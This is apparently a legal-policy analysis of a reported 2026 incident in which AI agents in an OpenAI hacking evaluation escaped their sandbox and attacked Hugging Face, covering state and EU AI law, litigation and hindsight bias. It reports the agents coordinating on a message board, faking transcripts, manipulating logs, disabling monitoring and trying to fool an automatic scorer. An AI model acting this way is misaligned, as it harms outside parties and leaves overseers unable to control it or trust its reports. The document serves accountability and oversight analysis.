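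- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

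Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or anything near $1 billion in damage from the break-in, so only the fourth kind could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats that as excluded too, because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation when the models got out. This is doubtful, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. LawAI points out that the agents got around the measures isolating them from one another and that some successfully faked their own transcripts, which looks much like deceiving a developer.

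The last condition is a better reason to think that OpenAI had no duty to report. LawAI argues that no developer can judge with confidence whether an incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and a developer in doubt has an obvious motive to decide that it does not. In addition, SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and LawAI says public data do not establish whether the prototype mainly responsible for the break-in exceeded that threshold.

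An incident that a developer doesn't have to report can still lead to penalties under other parts of the act. If OpenAI violated its published framework or inaccurately described its compliance, the attorney general could sue regardless of how much harm the break-in caused.

The law may change soon. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting proposals, which include baseline standards set by the state, wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. LawAI wants developers to report every escape from controls and every autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm results. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based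 on the proposals (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). New duties would normally apply only to later conduct, so anyone judging OpenAI's actions in July should use the law in force that month.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies another weakness, which is that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53 does require a developer that redacts its published documents to keep the unredacted text for five years. That would preserve a full copy of the framework, but not the logs that show whether anybody followed it.

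### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for the July incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that rule, the state would have had to prove that the remaining risk was unreasonable, which is close to what a claimant must prove in a negligence case. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and the amended text drops the rule.

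The remaining provisions are close to SB 53's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can sue them for making false statements or failing to report. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 version. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

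Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute, but a weaker one against a general rule like the one New York dropped, which did not depend on any particular technology.

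### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American statutes because it regulates what developers do about risk as well as what they publish. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. A developer could fully follow its own framework and still break Article 55 if the framework left a serious risk unmitigated.

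The European Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

To fine a developer, the Commission has to show that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar condition. It held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. If the court reads the AI Act in the same way, the Commission will not find this condition hard to meet.

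Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and OpenAI has signed. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory defines in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. It also sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. After an accident, the AI Office can check whether the developer's conduct matched its reasoning and whether that reasoning was sound. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

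The fact that OpenAI reported to the AI Office does not show that it was required to. Under the act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning models set up for a particular use, and did not adapt it for the models themselves. It adds that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, a break-in that only exposes data is not reportable.

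The Commission's guidelines and the code extend the reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code gives signatories five days to make an initial report. LawAI argues that the extended duty covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, and a model that copies itself out of a secure environment is the attacker. This interpretation fits the duty's purpose, because a regulator supervising dangerous models needs to know when one has attacked somebody. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a developer facing a fine could reply that the legislature chose narrower wording.

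There is also a dispute about whether the act covers unreleased models, because it applies mainly to models on the EU market. For the July incident, LawAI responds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, took part alongside the internal prototype. An incident involving only unreleased models might never be reported to the AI Office. LawAI also reports that OpenAI did not notify the office of an incident in May, in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI may have had a defensible legal reason for this, but for now developers largely decide for themselves which incidents to report to the office.

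### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is decades older than frontier AI and prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The attorney general has to prove only one of the three.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a practice is "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law, so violating SB 53 could also violate the UCL. Private claimants may try to bring UCL claims based on SB 53 violations, although only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. Nobody has yet tested this in court, but SB 53 states that it leaves rights and remedies under existing law intact.

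"Unfair" is much less clear, and California's courts have not agreed on a test for consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the practice and the company's reasons for it. Some require a conflict with a policy set out in specific legislation. Others require a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Where the judge weighs harm against benefit, the evidence would be much the same as in a negligence case.

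A practice is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general need not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. A developer that sincerely but wrongly describes its test environment as secure may therefore be liable under the UCL even if SB 53's exception would protect it. The statement also does not have to concern a risk to 50 lives or $1 billion in property.

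Civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted individual marketing communications as separate violations. The attorney general can also ask for an injunction, for restitution to people who lost money, and, under a law passed in 2023, for the company's profits from the practice. A judge decides these cases without a jury, as California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020).

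### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. In California, it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, though it need not affect them all equally. The state's Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang, that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if an ordinary person would find it seriously annoying or intolerable, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The attorney general must also prove that the defendant created the problem or helped to create it. The usual remedy is abatement, which means the defendant removes the nuisance or pays for its removal.

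A company's knowledge can decide a public nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in California homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. An attorney general suing an AI developer for public nuisance would want to show that the developer knew its models could escape and kept testing them in the same way.

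Lead paint was in many homes, however, while the July agents broke into one company. Boone reports that California's claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance relies on the risk its practices could pose to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Courts can order a company to stop before the most serious harm occurs, but the less harm there has been, the more the state will have to prove about the risk. Some courts have also refused to extend nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. An AI developer could cite that decision, but its position would be weaker if its models escaped during a test, because it was running the test itself and had not sold anything.

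The caption of California's complaint cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The older laws are attractive to an attorney general because they apply to models of any size and to harms far below $1 billion. California also mainly wants an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53 provides for penalties but not for such an order. The drawback of the older laws is that a judge deciding what is unfair or unreasonable has to consider the social value of the developer's work. A company with a popular product will have plenty of evidence of that value, which makes these claims much harder to prove than a broken written promise.

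### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI seek a court order but no money. They want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously researching them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the filing that none of the companies had yet responded in court.

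The court would have to judge the companies' safeguards before the catastrophe that the nonprofits fear has happened. The nonprofits cite past incidents, including the July break-in and a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police, but mainly as signs of what may follow. They also rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and the company told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

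Hindsight bias would affect this court less than one ruling after a disaster, but the judge would also have less evidence. An accident shows which safeguard failed. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic is serious evidence about the size of the risk, but it does not show which of five companies has inadequate safeguards, or what adequate ones would be.

The nonprofits may also struggle to get a decision on the merits. Since 2004, private claimants under the UCL have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare for the lawsuit. The nonprofits will probably rely on that decision. A court can also decline to hear a UCL case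 that would require it to settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's work, and freezing development at five companies seems to require both. An order to repair a particular test environment would be easier to justify and supervise.

### Existence, adherence, honesty or quality

| Law | Must a framework exist? | Must the developer follow it? | Must it be honest? | Must its safeguards be good enough? | Main sanction |
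|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes, about catastrophic risk and its framework | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for signatories of the code | Yes, for signatories of the code | Yes, in what it tells the Commission | Yes | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
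| UCL | Only if another law requires it | Only if another law requires it, or if it misled the public about doing so | Yes | Possibly, if poor safeguards are "unfair" | Up to $2,500 per violation; injunction; loss of profits |
| Public nuisance | No | No | No | Only if the result is a substantial and unreasonable interference with public rights | Abatement |

Suppose a developer's framework allows it to run hacking tests on an internet-connected network with nobody watching. The developer publishes this policy, describes it accurately and follows it. If its agents then escape and attack a hospital, the developer has probably not broken the rules on frameworks or honesty in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The AI Office could fine it for failing to mitigate the risk, if the EU AI Act covers the model, and California could try to prove that its conduct was unfair or a public nuisance. A competitor that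 promises weekly outside reviews of its test network and misses one could owe California up to $1 million, even if no agent escaped.

SB 53 lets developers decide how demanding their safety frameworks are, and this is partly deliberate. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since it lets developers design their own risk management and enables government to verify their claims about it. Even a bad framework gives legislators something to act on if it is accurate and public. But a court hearing a negligence claim should give compliance with SB 53 little weight unless the developer's framework was demanding.

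## Reconstructing what the developer knew: OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

To judge OpenAI's precautions by what it knew at the time, one has to go through its decisions in order and list only what its staff knew at each point. Most of the published information about the July break-in comes from the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. The report is detailed and in places unflattering, but OpenAI published it while under investigation. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had announced a subpoena two days earlier.

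OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. Agents escaped from the sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, then ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

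### The decision points

The table lists the points at which OpenAI's staff saw a warning or made a choice. OpenAI has not named the people involved or published the cost of any alternative, so the last two columns are only suggestions, based on ordinary security practice and what OpenAI changed afterwards. "Unknown" means OpenAI's report does not give the information.

| Date (2026) | What people saw | Who saw it | What OpenAI decided | What else it could have done | What that would have cost |
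|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | "An internal team", otherwise unknown | Unknown | Tell the security staff; search for similar cases | Unknown, probably some staff time |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run scanning the research network, and using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other machines | A monitoring tool raised an alert; incident responders investigated | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Pause the run; alert senior staff | Unknown, probably a delayed test |
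| 5 July | After an outage, signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the shared service | Monitoring systems raised an alert; responders investigated | Take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and fix the known flaws | Also find out how the agents had been cooperating before rebuilding the service | Unknown, probably a longer outage for other researchers |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service with the known flaws fixed | Unknown | Resume cybersecurity tests; who approved this is unknown | Wait for a fuller investigation; cut the tests off from the shared service; have staff watch them live | Unknown, probably slower tests and more staff |
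| 8–13 July | Nothing, as far as is known | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | No known decision | Monitor the agents' written reasoning automatically | Unknown, probably computing power and staff time |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | Ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data | Check whether its own agents had contacted Hugging Face | Unknown, probably some staff time |
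| 19 July | Unusual activity on internal accounts, later traced to ExploitGym | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders investigated | Begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert | Stop them at the first alert | Unknown, probably some lost results |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Responders, who then compared notes with Hugging Face | Tell Hugging Face of the link; block ExploitGym completely | Little that would have prevented the break-in | Not applicable |

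The May warning is the least well documented. OpenAI does not say which team noticed the agent, what that team did, or whether it told anyone responsible for security. If the security staff knew about the May warning, the 27 June alert was at least their second, and the advice to carry on looks much worse.

OpenAI also gives no reason for that advice. There may have been a good one, because a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking. It would help to know how often the monitoring tool had raised false alarms, since dozens a week would give the on-call staff some excuse for treating this alarm as routine. But the responders had identified an improvised message board, which was not part of the test.

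The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend on what is known so far. Two days earlier, responders had found that one of OpenAI's own services was compromised at administrator level. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, though it is unclear whether any staff looked at the results. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. A claimant would argue that fixing known flaws is poor protection against models whose task is to find new ones. OpenAI could reply that it followed normal practice by repairing a compromised system and then resuming work.

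It matters how disruptive a delay would have been. OpenAI had just suspended the tests briefly, so it could evidently manage a short delay. It later paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint. This suggests that OpenAI could also manage a longer pause, but by September it had much stronger reasons for one.

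The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, the second on Independence Day weekend. An investigator would want to know how many people were on duty and whether they could reach anyone with the authority to stop a test.

OpenAI's timeline also records that agents posted their first request on a message board on 12 May, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed it that day. When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning after the incident, it found that cheating and unauthorised probing of infrastructure had increased during training. OpenAI could probably have looked for these trends earlier, but because nobody had, it did not actually know about them. It should have known about them only if a careful developer would have run the analysis before July.

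The test itself may also have given OpenAI a warning. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI does not say when it learned that many tasks might be impossible. If it knew before July, it had a reason to expect persistent models to look for ways around them.

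Press reports suggest there were further warnings. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues repeated several in a letter to OpenAI on 3 August: an agent had left notes explaining how to escape internal constraints, earlier tests had shown monitoring systems disconnected, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The letter does not date these warnings, and it takes them from a Reuters report that relied partly on unnamed sources. The notes may be the same message board that OpenAI describes. Anyone adding the notes to the table would first need to rule this out to avoid counting one warning twice.

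### *California v. OpenAI*

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants a court order, OpenAI's profits from the violations, restitution, and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation, Xinhua reports. According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". A defendant in California normally has 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

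The two sides largely agree on what the agents did in July, but they describe OpenAI's part in it very differently.

| Subject | California's allegation | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | The controls reflected OpenAI's "understanding of the threat at the time", and the incident was "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" |
| Earlier signs | OpenAI "ignored or missed" them | Some could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight" |
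| Disabled safeguards | OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous | Some safeguards have to be off to measure a model's true abilities |
| Monitoring | OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about its oversight | Monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding, and OpenAI has since expanded it |
| Detection | OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack | OpenAI's own alert led it to contact Hugging Face, and the two companies then found the connection |
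| Other incidents | OpenAI has lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | Every major AI lab has identified the same challenge |

OpenAI is right that hindsight makes early signs look clearer, but this excuse works better for some signs than for others. The responders saw the message board at the time, on 27 June, though they may have needed hindsight to realise that it could help hundreds of agents organise an attack.

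Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to build the continuous, robust monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, one of the company's safety frameworks. OpenAI said it had concentrated on coding rather than research work, which supports the state's account of what the company monitored. Whether this also proves a breach depends on the framework's exact wording and scope.

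After the July incident, OpenAI reported over 80 losses of control to California's attorney general, having publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. The larger figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI's leaders knew of dozens of these cases before 7 July, restarting the tests was very hard to justify. If OpenAI found most of them in a later search of its records, or they happened after July, they show how common the problem is but very little about what OpenAI knew when it restarted. It would also help to know how many tests OpenAI ran in total and what it counts as losing control.

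The same caution applies to what OpenAI published in the autumn, which is not evidence of what it knew in July. Boone reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research published a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. This material could help California obtain an order governing future tests, since a judge deciding whether to grant one has to consider the current risk.

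OpenAI's comparison with other labs has some support. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If so, OpenAI's methods may have been fairly typical. But the comparison doesn't show whether a typical developer would have restarted the tests two days after finding its own service compromised.

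### What outsiders thought was foreseeable

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote afterwards that she had initially misunderstood the basic nature of the incident, assuming that a few agents had broken out separately to get the answers to their tests. In fact, 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack, most of them to find out how to fool the automatic scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Cotra considered the incident far more severe than any previously published case of AI models pursuing goals their developer did not intend.

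Cotra's surprise is good evidence that OpenAI could not reasonably have predicted the scale of the cooperation, because she is an expert and failed to guess it even after she knew about the break-in. Her surprise is much weaker evidence about the message board, because she had to rely on press reports, whereas OpenAI's responders had seen the board in June.

The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, was not surprised by the incident. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but had given them all access to a shared service connected to the internet. He calls this a classic isolation failure, and says that for over 30 years engineers have assumed that a sandbox will eventually fail and have added further defences behind it. In his view, OpenAI only had to assume that a model built to find security flaws might find one in its own test environment,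 without having to predict that agents would form large teams.

Horatau had OpenAI's account when he wrote on 31 August, so hindsight may have made the flaw look more obvious to him too. But the principle he relies on is much older than the incident, so it is better evidence than his lack of surprise. He adds that most mid-size organisations would recognise similar failures in their own systems. This suggests that OpenAI's security was not unusually bad, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary security was enough for this test, because most organisations do not ask a highly capable model to carry out attacks.

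Retrospective accounts can also get the order of events wrong. Horatau criticises OpenAI's clean-up after the first compromise for leaving behind material that agents used to regain control on 19 July. But according to OpenAI's timeline, agents stole the relevant signing key on 13 July, a week after that clean-up. The material probably came from this later intrusion, which OpenAI had not yet detected. Missing the intrusion was a monitoring failure, and it would be unfair to blame it on the people who did the repairs on 5 and 6 July.

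Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. On this evidence, a court would probably find that by 7 July OpenAI should have foreseen that agents in a hacking test might attack systems outside it, but not that it should have foreseen 700 agents attacking Hugging Face. By saying "entirely", the attorney general therefore claims more than he needs to and probably more than he can prove. A separate question is how likely OpenAI should have considered an escape, and nobody has published an estimate made before the restart.

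### Whose knowledge counts

OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communications "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had noticed an agent using it around 26 May. People at OpenAI knew most of the important facts, but apparently nobody had brought them together for those leaders.

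This would be a weak defence in a negligence case. A company can know things only through people, so the law often treats what employees learn in their work as known to the company. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a company as knowing whatever an agent (a person acting for it) knows and, with ordinary care, ought to pass on. Reporting a serious incident was presumably part of the responders' job, so a court would probably treat what they knew on 27 June as OpenAI's knowledge. It is less certain that a court would do the same for the May team, because OpenAI has not said what its members did. A security engineer would clearly have had to report forbidden internet access, but the duties of a researcher who came across it while debugging a training run might be less clear.

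Courts are more divided about combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. An appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, because otherwise a company could avoid liability by dividing up its work. But in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court would not let a jury combine employees' knowledge to prove that a company had knowingly made false claims to the government. Courts are generally more willing to combine the facts employees knew than to find a guilty state of mind by combining several innocent ones.

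Adding up the facts would show that OpenAI as a whole had the information to recognise the danger before the restart, but not that anyone deliberately ignored it. Negligence does not require deliberate disregard, and a claimant could argue that a reasonable company would have had a system for getting such information to decision-makers. OpenAI now expects paged staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This suggests that a similar rule was possible in June, although California's Evidence Code section 1151 bars claimants from using later precautions to prove negligence.

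The leaders' own knowledge would matter more if a private claimant sought punitive damages. In California, a company generally has to pay these for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent authorised or approved it, or was personally guilty of malice, oppression or fraud. Even very careless advice from an on-call engineer would not normally make the company liable for them.

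The AI agents had information about the attack as it happened, and they left tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's service. The rule that attributes employees' knowledge to their employer was made for people, so a court is unlikely to conclude that OpenAI knew everything its models had processed. But a claimant can still argue that OpenAI should have read the messages, especially because its responders already knew that agents had used the service this way.

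### What the outside investigation could examine

METR and Redwood Research produced the best independent account of the agents' behaviour, but the terms of their investigation excluded nearly all the decisions in the table. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and that virtually all the data came from that week. The investigation therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June, the discovery on 5 July or the eventual detection on 19 July. The period began on the day of the restart, but the scope did not include whether OpenAI should have restarted.

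The team had only six days on site to study the 1,300 transcripts. According to Cotra, it did not discover the agents' efforts to manipulate logs until its second-to-last day. This makes the absence of a finding less reassuring than it would be after several months' work, though it does not show that the team missed anything important.

The published report also contains redactions. OpenAI may have had good reasons for wanting them, since details of an attack can help other attackers. But outside readers can't tell whether a missing passage matters, while a court can often read the redacted text under a confidentiality order.

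OpenAI's technical report and the outside report may agree on a point without independently confirming it. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigators' findings, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. If both reports describe an agent's actions the same way, they may be based on the same transcripts. There is no independent account of OpenAI's own decisions in June and July.

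OpenAI hired other experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, and says it retained them to assist its lawyers. OpenAI could therefore argue that their reports are confidential legal material, but this argument does not always succeed. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

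### Preserving and obtaining the records

The information missing from the table may be in OpenAI's internal records, if the company has kept them. In their August letter, the 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material and warned that it could face sanctions if it did not. The Iowa Attorney General's list includes all material on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion and on earlier intrusions by its agents. It also covers employees' complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards, including more human monitoring. These complaints and recommendations could be especially useful, because an employee who asked for more monitoring may have estimated its cost, and anyone who refused may have given a reason.

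In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when litigation is reasonably foreseeable, which it took to mean probable rather than merely possible. OpenAI's duty probably began on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the break-in, and certainly no later than the letter of 3 August. If it had routinely deleted the May team's messages before then, it probably broke no duty to preserve them, but the state would still have to prove its case without them.

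Stopping an attack can also destroy evidence. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders deleted accounts the agents had created, wiped compromised machines and started rebuilding the affected systems. They had to take control back from the agents, but they could copy the data before deleting it. OpenAI says it preserved the shared service's storage on 5 July and, after the incident, moved the research models' weights to restricted storage. An expert might therefore be able to run the same models again, although recreating the exact conditions of July would be difficult.

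California's Evidence Code section 413 allows a jury to consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence when deciding what to infer from the evidence against that party. The section should not apply to records lost through ordinary deletion or necessary repairs, so a judge needs to know when and why each record disappeared.

California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The complaint alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply", Headwaters Wire reports, and Johnson says it accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. A company can have legitimate reasons for withholding material, such as an overly broad demand or an unrepaired security flaw, and no court has decided whether OpenAI had such reasons.

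The dispute affects how much weight the complaint deserves. The attorney general had few of OpenAI's internal records when he wrote it, so much of what he alleges about the company's knowledge probably comes from OpenAI's own publications. Where the complaint repeats those publications, it does not corroborate them. The lawsuit gives the state stronger powers, including questioning OpenAI's employees under oath. The state should first ask why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, and what that person had been told.

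## Allowing for hindsight bias: what the experiments show

A judge with a complete list of what OpenAI's staff knew on 7 July would still not be in their position, because the judge also knows that OpenAI's agents went on to break into Hugging Face. Psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment since the 1970s. Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the first experiments, writes in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. The book described how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. The alert of 27 June stands out now, but it may have been similarly hard to pick out at the time if false alarms were common.

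### The basic effect

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) reports experiments in which students read short accounts of events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four possible endings had been. Fischhoff told one group no ending and told each of the other groups that a different ending had occurred. Students told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among students told no ending. Being told an ending made it seem more likely, whether or not it was true, and affected which facts in the account the students considered relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, which is roughly what a court asks of a juror, and the bias remained.

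Later researchers divided the bias into three parts, which Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, treat as levels:

- Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier estimate. An engineer who thought on 27 June that the run was safe might sincerely testify that it had always worried her.
- Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism".
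- Foreseeability, in the psychologists' sense, is the belief that one could have predicted the event oneself. An expert witness might be sure that he would have stopped the test.

A note dated before the accident can correct the engineer's memory. It helps a judge or an expert witness less, because they made no estimate at the time and have to imagine what they would have estimated.

Roese and Vohs write that the bias is stronger when an event is easy to explain. A surprising event can also produce a strong bias, but only once people have found a coherent explanation for it. The July incident surprised many people, and OpenAI's technical report now explains step by step how the agents got out. Someone who has just read that report is poorly placed to judge how likely an escape looked on 7 July.

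Hindsight bias can also distort what people learn from an accident. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they had to learn and so may expect too few surprises in future.

### How large and how reliable it is

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is small to moderate on average. In 1991, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as more likely. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is close to the 1991 result when both are converted to the same scale. With a difference of that size, someone who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than someone who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, instead of the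 50 percent expected without hindsight bias.

A shift of that size can still change many verdicts, because liability often depends on whether a probability is above or below some threshold. A small shift is enough if most people's estimates are just below the threshold, but it makes little difference if they are far below it. Almost everyone is unfamiliar with judging the containment of AI agents. For unfamiliar tasks, *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (LaBine and LaBine, 1996) cites an estimate by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham that 18 to 27 percent of observers may change their decision when they know that an event occurred.

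FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the effect, and Seda's team concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. Both of these unsuccessful studies also examined depressive symptoms. Their results are a reason not to assume that every group will show the bias with every set of materials. But a non-significant result does not prove there is no effect, and most of the evidence still supports a real one.

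### Mock jurors

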